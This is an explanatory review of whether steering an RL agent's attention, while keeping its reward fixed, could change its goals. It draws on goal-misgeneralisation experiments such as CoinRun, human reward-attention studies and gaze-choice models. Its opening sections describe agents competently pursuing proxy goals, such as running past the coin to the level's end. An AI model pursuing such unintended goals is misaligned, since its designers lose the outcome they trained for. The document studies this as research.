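# Steering what an AI system attends to as a way of changing its goals

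## Attention, reward and goals: what the question means

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. The score is called the reward, and designers choose what earns it in the hope of choosing what the agent will pursue. A designer might also be able to change what the agent pursues by keeping the reward the same and changing which parts of its surroundings the agent takes into account. Clinicians have tried something similar with people, training patients to respond away from pictures of alcohol or drugs in order to weaken their addictions. Whether such an approach works on an artificial agent depends a good deal on what "attention" and "goal" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

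### Reward and policy

An agent acts in steps. At step *t* it finds itself in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and arrives in a new state, and a reward function *R* gives that step a number. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the expected total reward,

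$$V^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula puts *R* inside the agent. Reward presses on the parameters during training, and what comes out is a policy. Many different policies can earn the same total on the situations that training happens to supply.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent still dodged and jumped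 well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Similarly, an agent trained in mazes with a piece of cheese always in the top-right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

This work first circulated in 2021, when the team called the problem "objective robustness failure". The 2022 version adopted the name now in common use, goal misgeneralisation, from Rohin Shah and colleagues. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations, because that goal coincided with the rewarded one during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes this from capability misgeneralisation, where the agent acts incompetently in the new setting, and from reward misspecification, where the designer rewarded the wrong thing. The CoinRun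 agent showed neither of these other failures, since it was skilful and its reward was correct.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise when reward fails to separate a true goal (reach the cheese) from a proxy goal (reach the corner). They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Reward on such a level never penalises perfect pursuit of the proxy. Real training also stops a little short of the optimum. They prove that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than that shortfall (with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1), a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as near enough optimal. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find such a policy, but in their experiments it often did.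 In two of three small maze games, ordinary training produced misgeneralising agents until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals; in the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

A known remedy, which also leaves the reward function unchanged, is to add training levels where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the result. Any method that works through attention has to compete with this remedy. An attention-based method would be useful mainly when nobody has thought of the proxy or nobody can build levels that expose it.

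*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) partly answers the question of what settles an agent's goal when reward does not. It follows up another of the maze experiments, in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The original agent usually took the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents with the same reward and procedure, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the mazes used in training. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many of these agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

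They attribute this to the way images reach the network, as separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow object shows up in both red and green, so an agent can find it through either. Agents that came to rely on green would then go for green things. The data fit this explanation fairly well. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line predicted its choice between the gem and the red line, with an R² of 0.56, which leaves a lot of the variation unexplained. The researchers also did not set any agent's channel by hand, so this is a correlation across agents. It is still close to the case at issue, because the reward stayed the same while agents that used different parts of the input seem to have pursued different things.

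### Three things called attention

In psychology, attention is the selection of some information for further processing at the expense of the rest. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes it as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". In a typical experiment, people keep their eyes on a central point while a cue tells them where a striped patch is about to appear. They judge the tilt of the stripes less well when the patch appears somewhere else. The image on the retina can be identical in both cases, so the difference arises in the processing. Selection can be deliberate, as in this task, or involuntary, as when people notice a single red shape among black ones without trying. The recent paper *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* also describes attention as selection, and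 says the brain selects information for perception, learning or memory, of which learning matters most for goals.

The word has a narrower, arithmetical meaning in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers, a vector. Units called heads, eight per layer in the original design, carry information from one position to another. For the current position a head computes a query vector *q*, roughly a description of what to look for. For each position *j* that it may read from, it computes a key *k*, against which to match the query, and a value *v*, the content to pass on. Then

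$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j .$$

Attention scores each position by how well its key matches the query, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. The shares *a* are the attention weights. Dividing the scores by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in the key, keeps them from growing with the size of the vectors. Without this division, the softmax could put almost all the weight on one position and leave very little gradient for training.

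If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the positions' values are 10, 20 and 30, the head's output is about 14.2. Raising the last score from 0 to 1 changes the weights to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the output rises to about 16.4. The first two positions lose weight even though their scores stay the same. Setting a position's score to minus infinity gives it a weight of zero, and Vaswani and colleagues use this to stop a position from reading text that comes after it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares attention to a memory in which the weights pick out addresses and the output is an average of what those addresses hold. Changing the weights therefore changes the average without changing what the addresses hold.

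The weights resemble a limited resource because they must sum to one, but the likeness to human attention does not go much further. Lindsay points out that this form of attention has no obvious top-down signal from the needs of the task, and suggests that its nearest relative in psychology may be priming, in which one stimulus alters the processing of the next. Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, review comparisons between attention weights and readers' eye movements. Both can serve as distributions over words, but how well they match varies with the model and the layer, and a good match is not evidence of a shared mechanism. A result about people's gaze is therefore a reason to run the experiment on a transformer, but cannot replace it. The weights also do not measure influence directly, since a head may put a large weight on a position whose value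 hardly affects the output. Lindsay warns that attention weights do not always explain a model's behaviour.

The third sense, feature reliance, is how much an agent's behaviour changes when someone alters or removes a feature of its input. It applies to any agent, even one without attention weights. Langosco and colleagues measured something close to it in the CoinRun agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates the reward still to come. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

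As a shortcut, researchers often draw a saliency map, a computed picture of which parts of an input influenced the output. Some methods use gradients, and others blur or mask patches of the image and see how the output changes. These maps estimate which features a system relies on, and they can mislead. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an agent that plays Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they mirrored the brick pattern, the highlighted area did not move with the tunnel. They also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

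Practice may not have changed much since. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the usual procedure as inspecting a few maps from a single agent by eye. The maps are also hard to test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of the common check, deleting the highlighted pixels, depend on choices such as what replaces them. It is safer to change the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues recommend, by moving the coin or the tunnel and seeing what the agent does.

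### How to tell that a goal has changed

Here, a goal is what an agent competently brings about across situations, as shown by its choices when two possible objectives require different actions. This definition is based only on behaviour. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter one, an internally represented goal, which requires the agent to select its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. It is an open question how far ordinary existing agents do this, and the behavioural definition can be applied without settling it. It can also be applied when parts of an agent conflict. When Langosco and colleagues made CoinRun's end wall passable, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although its critic assigned the highest value to standing just in front of it.

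An agent's goal may also vary with circumstances. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent from the same family, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged at some point, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three measures of distance, they could predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps needed to get there. For an agent like this, a changed goal could well mean a change in how often it pursues each target.

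Interfering with an agent's attention can change its behaviour without changing its goal. For example, an agent that seeks coins will miss a coin it cannot see. Three tests help distinguish such cases from a real change of goal.

1. **Conflict.** The agent chooses differently when two objectives pull apart, and it remains competent. If it merely gets lost, it has lost a capability.
2. **Persistence.** The difference remains after the intervention ends.
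3. **Transfer.** The difference carries over to situations that played no part in the intervention.

The conflict test needs a baseline, because an agent on its way to one object will sometimes run into the other. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the second object invisible, their agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference. Temporary interventions fail the persistence test most clearly. Mini and colleagues could redirect their maze agent by editing its internal activations, but such an edit works only while it is in place.

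Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show that all this can be measured at scale. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, in one stage or in two stages with different target objects. They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and counted which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting. Agents also kept some preference for features of the first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. Brown and Young changed which object earned the reward, not what the agents attended to, and they used one type of network with one random seed per agent. Their results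 still give an idea of what a lasting change of goal looks like in the data.

### From reward to lasting goals

Changing a system's goals by steering its attention depends on several links, the first of which is from reward to attention. Lindsay's *Corrigendum* (2021) to her review restates the basic finding that people's attention is drawn to previously rewarded stimuli even when those stimuli no longer bring reward. If artificial agents behave similarly, attention is part of how reward shapes their behaviour, but a reward left in place may also draw attention back to where it was before anyone intervened.

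Attention must then affect choice. If that were its only effect, steering could pass the conflict test but would fail the persistence test once it stopped. A more lasting change has to come through learning. Lindsay describes an experiment by Turk-Browne and colleagues in which people watched a stream of red and green shapes while attending to one of the colours. Certain shapes tended to appear together in threes. People learned to recognise these triplets as familiar only if they were in the attended colour. Attention may similarly affect what a transformer learns, because the gradients that train it pass through the attention weights.

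The coin example bears most directly on the remaining link, from learning to lasting goals. In the original CoinRun levels, running to the end and reaching the coin earned the same reward, so nothing in training would have weakened a preference for either, however the agent had acquired it. Once some levels separate the two, the reward favors one of them. One would therefore expect the effects of steered attention to last longest where two goals earn the same reward, and to be hard to sustain where continued training rewards the agent for attending to something else.

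## How reward trains attention in people and in artificial agents

Most of what psychologists know about how reward affects attention comes from studies of an effect called value-driven attentional capture. A stimulus that once came with a reward later draws people's attention against their will, even when it no longer brings one, does not stand out and is irrelevant to their task. *Value-driven attentional capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011) introduced the test that many later experiments adapt. Research on artificial agents is much more recent and examines which objects on a screen an agent comes to rely on under different reward rules.

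### The original experiment

Twenty-six people began with 1,008 training trials. Each trial showed a set of circles in different colours, exactly one of them red or green, and the task was to find that circle and report whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half the participants, a correct answer earned 5¢ on 80% of trials with a red circle and 1¢ on the rest, while green had the opposite odds. The other half had the colours swapped. The more valuable colour was worth an average of 4.2¢ per correct answer, and the other 1.8¢. The researchers did not mention these odds, so people could learn them only from experience. The payment did not depend on which key was correct, so no movement became more valuable than another.

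The payments then stopped. In 480 test trials, people looked for the odd shape out among six, such as a diamond among circles, and again reported the line inside it. They were told to ignore colour, which no longer mattered. On half the trials, one of the five other shapes was red or green. The target was never either colour, and because all six shapes differed in colour, the red or green one did not stand out.

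People took 665 milliseconds on average to respond when neither colour was present, 673 with the low-value colour and 681 with the high-value one. The largest slowing, 16 milliseconds, is about 2.4% of the response time. A few badly disrupted trials probably did not cause it, because even the fastest quarter of responses was slower with a high-value distractor present. Error rates did not differ.

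Anderson and colleagues then ran a shorter version on 24 new people, with 240 trials in each phase and double the rewards. Nineteen of them retook the test 4 to 21 days later without further training. The table gives the mean times in milliseconds for all the experiments. Two groups never earned rewards for a colour, so neither colour had a higher value, and their entries are for red and green.

| Training before the test | People | No distractor | Low-value colour | High-value colour |
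|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 rewarded trials | 26 | 665 | 673 | 681 |
| 240 rewarded trials | 24 | 667 | 675 | 682 |
| The same 240 trials, 4–21 days earlier | 19 | 614 | 624 | 630 |
| 1,008 trials for a flat fee | 10 | 602 | 606 (red) | 593 (green) |
| None | 8 | 698 | 696 (red) | 700 (green) |

The shorter version also gave some evidence that attention moved to the distractor. When a target appeared where a high-value distractor had been on the previous trial, people responded 66 milliseconds slower than when it appeared elsewhere. If the colour had only slowed responses in general, the delay would not have been specific to that location. Anderson and colleagues think people looked there, disengaged, and were then briefly reluctant to return.

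The flat-fee group was a check on whether practice alone could explain the slowing. These ten people also spent a thousand trials looking for red and green and earned the same $25 or so, but they were not paid after each trial, and the old target colours did not slow them. A deliberate search strategy left over from training therefore looks unlikely to be the cause. But with only ten people, the evidence is weak. The green distractor appeared to speed this group up by 9 milliseconds, more than half the size of the effect in question, so a habit that slowed people by several milliseconds could easily have gone unnoticed.

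This control also can't show that the amount of reward matters. Taking away the payments removes the association between a colour and money, but it also removes any motivation from earning something on each trial. Comparing the high-value and low-value colours within the same people avoids that problem. The 2011 paper reported a trend across the three conditions but not this comparison. A later reanalysis that pooled the two rewarded experiments gave response times of 682 milliseconds for the high-value colour and 674 for the low-value colour, a significant difference (p = 0.034).

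### Value or a habit of searching

In 2016, Sha and Jiang found evidence for the objection about habit. They trained people to search for colours without any reward, and the old target colours still slowed them afterwards, by about as much as after rewarded training. Researchers from the same programme as the original experiment replied with a larger replication, in which they trained forty people with reward and forty without. After rewarded training, the mean response times were 688 milliseconds with no distractor, 689 with the low-value colour and 698 with the high-value one. After unrewarded training, they were 674 without an old target colour and 673 with one. The high-value colour slowed people significantly more than either the low-value colour (p = 0.027) or an unrewarded former target (p = 0.025).

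The two procedures differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. Sha and Jiang gave their unrewarded group 768 training trials, compared with 240 in the replication, and tested them the next day. Their rewarded participants earned a bonus of only $2 to $4, against about $13 in the replication. Long practice may well build a search habit that brief practice does not. Chance could also explain much of the disagreement, because an experiment with forty people has only about a 55% probability of detecting the usual difference between high-value and low-value colours. A single null result from an experiment that size is weak evidence, and a string of mixed results is roughly what one would expect.

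Recent accounts include both causes. *The Attention Habit II* groups them under "selection history", meaning that attention depends on past experience as well as on current goals and on how conspicuous things are. Stimuli gain priority if they came with reward or punishment, or if people have often searched for them. Neither influence is automatic in every setting. *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture* reports that changing how reliably people knew the target's colour could abolish the difference between high-value and low-value colours. Two pairs of former targets with equal average payoffs also captured attention to different degrees, and having been a target was not always enough to slow responses. The same laboratory has since studied information itself as a source of capture in *Information-driven attentional capture* (Doyle,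 Volkova and colleagues, 2025).

The effect of reward on attention hardly shows in people's behaviour while they are still earning the reward. In a companion study from 2011, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, people responded only 3.4 milliseconds faster to high-reward targets than to low-reward ones during training. The difference was not significant and did not grow over about a thousand trials. The larger replication found no reliable difference in training either. The learned priority became visible only when the task changed and the colour linked to reward became a distractor. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's performance in training did not show whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

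### Colours that signal reward but were never targets

In the original design, people first earn money by finding a colour and then have to ignore it. They may therefore attend to the colour because reward has strengthened that response, much as it might strengthen pressing a lever, rather than because the colour is valuable. Le Pelley and colleagues ruled out this explanation in 2015 with a design that *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* describes. The target is always a shape, and a single coloured distractor signals how much a fast, correct response will earn but never indicates the right answer. People still responded more slowly when the distractor signalled a high reward, and they kept looking at it even when doing so cancelled the payment.

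In *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, the colours that signalled reward during learning appeared where people were already looking, so nobody practised turning towards them. In a later test without rewards, 24 people took 729 milliseconds to respond with a high-value distractor and 720 with a low-value one. Pairing a stimulus with reward seems to be enough to give it priority in attention.

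The best evidence on what happens when the reward ends comes from *On the reliability of value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2024), an online experiment with 182 people. Participants earned 0.1 points for each millisecond by which they beat one second, and ten times as many when the distractor had the high-value colour. They averaged 713 milliseconds on high-value trials and 699 on low-value ones, so they were slower when speed earned more. On a high-value trial, the extra 14 milliseconds lost them about 14 of the 301 points they would have earned at the faster speed. After 288 trials, the researchers told participants they would earn no more points and had them do another 288. The difference was still 12 milliseconds, with no sign of decline from block to block, and nearly 10 in the last two blocks.

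These participants knew from the start which colour meant a bonus, so some of them may have watched for it on purpose until it became a habit. Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026), in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, did not give this information to their 153 new participants. The task and scoring were much the same, but on 12 to 24 of the 288 trials, one group had to report the colour of the distractor they had just seen, and the other group had to report which side of the screen it had been on. Correct reports earned the same number of points in both groups, whichever colour had appeared.

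Among people who reported colour, the high-value distractor slowed responses by 10.4 milliseconds more than the low-value one did (95% interval 4.0 to 16.8). Among those who reported location, the difference was 1.2 milliseconds (−5.3 to 7.6). The two groups knew about equally little about how colours related to bonuses. People who knew more showed more capture, but adjusting for this did not remove the difference between the groups. The researchers registered their prediction in advance, which strengthens the result, but the evidence for a difference between the groups is not very strong (one-sided p = 0.025), and the interval for the location group is compatible with a small effect.

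This result is useful for anyone hoping to steer attention without changing reward. Both groups saw the same colours under the same scoring rule, but the colours gained a lasting priority only, or at least mainly, in the group that had to notice them. Attention during learning seems to determine whether reward trains later attention. However, the experiment measured distraction, not what people wanted or chose.

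### How large and how stable the effect is

*Reward-driven distraction*, a meta-analysis by Rusz and colleagues, pooled 91 experiments and found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.48. The standard deviation here is that of individual people's differences between high-reward and low-reward trials. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 64% of people would be slower with the high-reward distractor. The recent online experiments match this average only in part. When Garre-Frutos and colleagues combined their own studies, the effect was 0.36 when instructions or the task had directed people to the rewarded colour, and 0.08, not reliably above zero, when neither had.

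The average comes from a fairly narrow set of experiments. According to the supplement, 65 of the 91 experiments used colour as the rewarded feature, 59 used visual search, and 49 came from the laboratories of Anderson, Le Pelley and Theeuwes. Effects varied with the task, measure and laboratory. Le Pelley's group reported larger effects on average. Rusz and colleagues suggest this is because the group favours tasks that yield large effects; it also used a bigger gap between high and low rewards. Effects did not differ significantly between people who had learned by responding to the rewarded stimulus and those who had learned only by seeing it alongside reward. That agrees with the experiments in which the rewarded colour was never a target.

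The effect of reward on attention can be real on average and still be a poor measure of any one person. In *Test–retest reliability of value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson and Kim (2018) tracked the eyes of thirty people and invited them back four to five weeks later to repeat both the training and the test. Twenty-three returned. The amount by which the high-value colour slowed each person was barely correlated between visits (r = 0.113), but how often their eyes went to it first was much more stable (r = 0.798). Because everyone repeated the training, these figures show how stable a person's susceptibility is, not whether a learned bias lasts a month. Anderson and Yantis did report in 2013 that capture can persist for more than half a year after training. Measures taken within one session are more consistent than slowing was across visits. Garre-Frutos and colleagues split each person's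 trials into random halves and found a typical agreement of 0.59 while rewards were available and 0.48 afterwards, but the first figure ranged from 0.14 to 0.85 across 288 reasonable ways of processing the data. Using more trials helped most.

These numbers affect the links with personality and ability that Anderson and colleagues reported in 2011. People with a smaller visual working memory, the capacity to hold a few seen items in mind for a moment, were more distracted by the valuable colour, with a correlation of −0.47 in both the long and the short version. More impulsive people were also more distracted, but only after the long training; in the short version the correlation was 0.09. Measurement error shrinks correlations according to

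$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y},$$

where the two ρ's are the reliabilities of the measures, between 0 and 1. If response-time capture had a reliability of 0.113, no correlation with it should exceed about 0.34 except by luck, even if the other measure were perfect. The working-memory result is probably not an accident, since it appeared in two separate samples, and the retest figure is itself uncertain: with 23 people its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.5. The impulsivity result has less behind it. The same problem hampers anyone who wants to know whether a treatment has changed a patient's attention, and Anderson and Kim recommend eye movements for that purpose. The interest in patients comes from a proposed connection with incentive salience, the motivational pull that cues for reward can acquire, which reviews such as *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*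 discuss.

### Two balls and three reward rules

The nearest equivalent for artificial agents is an experiment in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Beylier, Selder and colleagues first posted in November 2025. They built three versions of Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and trained separate agents on each.

- **Baseline:** There is one ball. The agent gets +1 when the ball passes the opponent and −1 when it passes the agent.
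- **Distractor:** A second ball bounces around in the same way and earns nothing.
- **Dual:** The second ball earns +1 each time the agent hits it and −1 each time the agent misses it.

The agents learned by a policy-gradient method. When an action turns out better than expected, training adjusts the network's parameters to make that action more likely in similar situations. The same adjustment strengthens the influence of whatever information on the screen helped produce the action. The agents come to rely on one ball or the other as a by-product of these adjustments, since no part of the procedure explicitly involves attention.

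To estimate this reliance, Beylier and colleagues turned saliency maps into an "attention profile", with one number for each object on the screen:

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\,R^{(k)}_o(x).$$

Here *X* is a fixed set of 50 game images, and *S* is the set of units in the network's last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of its output. The first factor is how much unit *k* contributed to the output for image *x*, and the second is how much the pixels of object *o* contributed to that unit. If a unit contributes 0.5 to the output and the ball's pixels supply 0.4 of the unit's activity, the unit adds 0.2 to the ball's total. Because the images are fixed, any change in the profile during training must come from the network.

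In all three games, the profiles developed in a similar order. The displayed scores dominated at first, then the moving balls, then the opponent's paddle, and finally the agent's own paddle, which gained weight at about the time the agents began to play better. By the end of training, agents in the baseline and distractor games relied mostly on the first ball, while agents in the dual game relied mostly on the second. With 50 trained agents per version, the researchers compared the two games with two balls using a statistic *R*, which is 0 when profiles from different groups are no further apart than profiles from the same group, and 1 when the groups separate completely. *R* was 0.97. The other three saliency methods showed the same ball preferences, though less sharply.

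Reward may not explain all of that separation. In the distractor game the second ball bounces off both paddles, while in the dual game it passes through the opponent's paddle. The images contain the same objects, but the second ball differs in both its motion and its reward, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reward. Colour is an unlikely explanation, because another 20 agents per version, trained with the balls' colours swapped, developed the same pattern.

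The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents went most often for the ball that dominated their profiles. Agents from the distractor game mostly chose the first ball but sometimes went for the second, which had never earned them anything but still had some weight in their profiles.

Generalisation explains the agents' attention to the second ball more simply than attentional capture by past reward does. The second ball has the same shape as the valuable one and bounces the same way. The agents also see the game in greyscale, where the standard conversion gives the two balls a brightness of about 236 and 226 on a scale up to 255. Hitting the wrong ball carries no penalty unless it makes the agent miss the right one, so training does little to remove the tendency. Capture by past reward requires a past reward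 and a test made after that reward has ended, but the second ball was never rewarded and the first was rewarded throughout training. A closer analogue would first reward the second ball, then stop rewarding it, and then test whether the agent still relied on it as training continued. Brown and Young's two-stage training had this structure, and their agents kept some preference for features of the first target, but Brown and Young measured choices, not attention.

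The match between profile and choice is also only a correlation. The reward rule shaped the whole network, which produces both the profile and the choices, so the two would tend to agree even if the saliency method picked up nothing that caused the choice. To show that attention drives the preference, researchers would have to change how much an agent relies on one ball without changing the reward rule, then repeat the choice test.

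### When reward leaves attention open

Beylier and colleagues came closer to an intervention. They trained agents to play the Atari game Breakout, ten with each of four learning algorithms, all with the same reward. Early on, all the agents came to rely less on the bricks and the on-screen score and more on the ball and paddle, before their results improved noticeably. Later, the bricks rose to about 60% of the attention profile in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. Final scores do not explain this split, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points, while DQN reached about 200.

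When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents scored almost no points, while the A2C and PPO agents scored almost as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks didn't affect any of the agents. These results confirmed what the profiles had suggested about which features each agent relied on.

This is partly because DQN and QR-DQN train repeatedly on a replay buffer, a memory of past moments in the game, so rare configurations of bricks can have a large influence. The researchers varied the size of the buffer from a hundred moments to a million. The bricks made up about 60% of the profile with large buffers and about 25% with small ones, close to the figure for the other algorithms. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three agents per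 setting.

Changing the environment can have a similar effect. In another task, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. When the buttons stayed in place, the agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision, since they could find a button without looking at it. When the buttons shifted by 10 centimetres at random during training, the agents relied significantly more on seeing them (p = 0.009), but performed far worse. A repeat with a second saliency method found a change in the same direction but was inconclusive.

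Reward does train attention in these agents, but it can leave much of what they attend to undetermined, and design choices unrelated to the reward then determine the rest. This is encouraging for the idea of steering attention separately, but it does not yet show that doing so can steer a goal. An agent that fails when the bricks change colour has lost a capability rather than changed its goal, and nobody gave the Breakout agents a choice between two objectives. Altering the replay buffer also changes which experiences the agent learns from, so it affects much more than attention.

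## Whether directing people's attention changes what they choose and value

Directing attention can change goals only if attention influences preferences as well as following them. People tend to choose what they look at most, but this could be because they look at what they already like. Much of the evidence comes from a task in which hungry volunteers rate snacks one at a time, then choose between pairs while a camera tracks their eyes. At the end, they get to eat one of the snacks they chose. They usually pick the snack they looked at for longer, and often the one they looked at last.

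### The attentional drift diffusion model

In 2010, Ian Krajbich and colleagues explained this pattern with a model in which looking at an option helps to cause its choice. Their attentional drift diffusion model extends an older account of decisions, the drift diffusion model, in which a person adds up noisy evidence over time. Evidence for one option pushes a running total up, evidence for the other pushes it down, and the person decides when the total reaches an upper or lower bound. Krajbich and colleagues added the assumption that an option counts for less while the person is looking at the other one. If the snacks on the left and right have values *v*<sub>L</sub> and *v*<sub>R</sub>, the running total *E* changes in each millisecond by

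$$\Delta E=\begin{cases} d\,(v_L-\theta v_R)+\varepsilon & \text{while looking left}\\ d\,(\theta v_L-v_R)+\varepsilon & \text{while looking right.}\end{cases}$$

Here *d* sets the speed, ε is random noise, and θ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The person chooses the left snack if *E* reaches +1 first and the right snack if it reaches −1 first. If θ were 1, gaze would make no difference. Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to snack choices and estimated θ at 0.3, so a snack loses 70% of its value while the person is looking at the other one.

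Suppose someone spends a share *p* of the time looking left and switches often enough that only this share matters. The average push is then *d* times

$$D=\frac{1+\theta}{2}\,(v_L-v_R)+(1-\theta)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)(v_L+v_R).$$

The first term comes from the difference between the snacks and the second from gaze. With a steady push and noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of reaching the upper bound first is

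$$P(\text{left})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2dD/\sigma^2}}.$$

The fitted values were *d* = 0.0002 and σ = 0.02, so 2*d*/σ² equals 1 and the exponent is −*D*. The table shows the resulting chance of choosing the left snack, which is the worse one in both pairs.

| Ratings of the left and right snacks | Looking left 50% of the time | Looking left 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 34% | 53% |
| 2 and 9 | 1% | 2% |

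The longer look adds 0.77 to *D* in both pairs, because the ratings add up to 11 in both. In the close pair, this outweighs the left snack's disadvantage of 0.65 and makes it a slight favourite. In the lopsided pair, *D* only rises from −4.55 to −3.78, which hardly affects the choice.

Because the gaze term depends on the sum of the two values, where people look should affect their choice more when they like both snacks a lot. If they dislike both, the sum is negative and the term changes sign, so looking longer at one snack should make them less likely to choose it.

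### Experiments that control looking

A team tested an early version of the model in 2008 by controlling how long people saw each option. Sixty people who liked junk food watched pictures of two snacks alternate on a screen, six times each. One snack appeared for 300 milliseconds at a time and the other for 900. The researchers paired snacks that the participants had rated similarly beforehand. People chose the left snack 7.3 percentage points more often when it had the longer exposure, though this result was only marginally significant (p < 0.068).

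A second experiment, with 105 people, included foods that many of them disliked, such as Spam and baby food. The researchers strongly encouraged participants to eat at least three spoonfuls of whatever they chose. Longer exposure made people 11.2 points more likely to choose a neutral or liked food and 7 points less likely to choose a disliked one. In a third experiment, 98 people chose between art posters, and the effect was 9.7 points. The model predicts the reversal for disliked foods, which also makes it unlikely that participants were favouring whichever option the experimenters seemed to emphasise. However, exposure also had a large effect on neutral foods, where the model implies almost none.

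These experiments meet the conflict test to a small degree, since people chose differently while remaining sensitive to how much they liked each option. They did not test persistence or transfer. They also did not measure whether people enjoyed the food more, so exposure may have changed the decision without changing how much people valued eating it.

Bhatnagar and Orquin pooled experiments of this kind in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022). Each experiment offered two options, so people would choose the favoured one 50% of the time if attention had no effect.

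| What the experimenters controlled | Choice of the favoured option | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total time each option was visible | 54.1% | 52.3–56.0% |
| Which option people looked at last | 53.2% | 51.8–54.7% |
| Which option people looked at first | 50.7% | 49.7–51.6% |

Bhatnagar and Orquin found signs of a small publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the effects slightly. Drawing someone's first look to an option seems to do little or nothing, while longer exposure has a modest effect.

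The fitted model implies much larger effects than the 2008 experiments measured. In those experiments, one option was shown for 75% of the viewing time. If someone rates two snacks 5 each, the formula above gives an 85% chance of choosing the one shown longer, but the measured effects for liked items correspond to about 54% to 56%. The comparison is rough, because people in the experiments saw one picture at a time and could not respond until the end.

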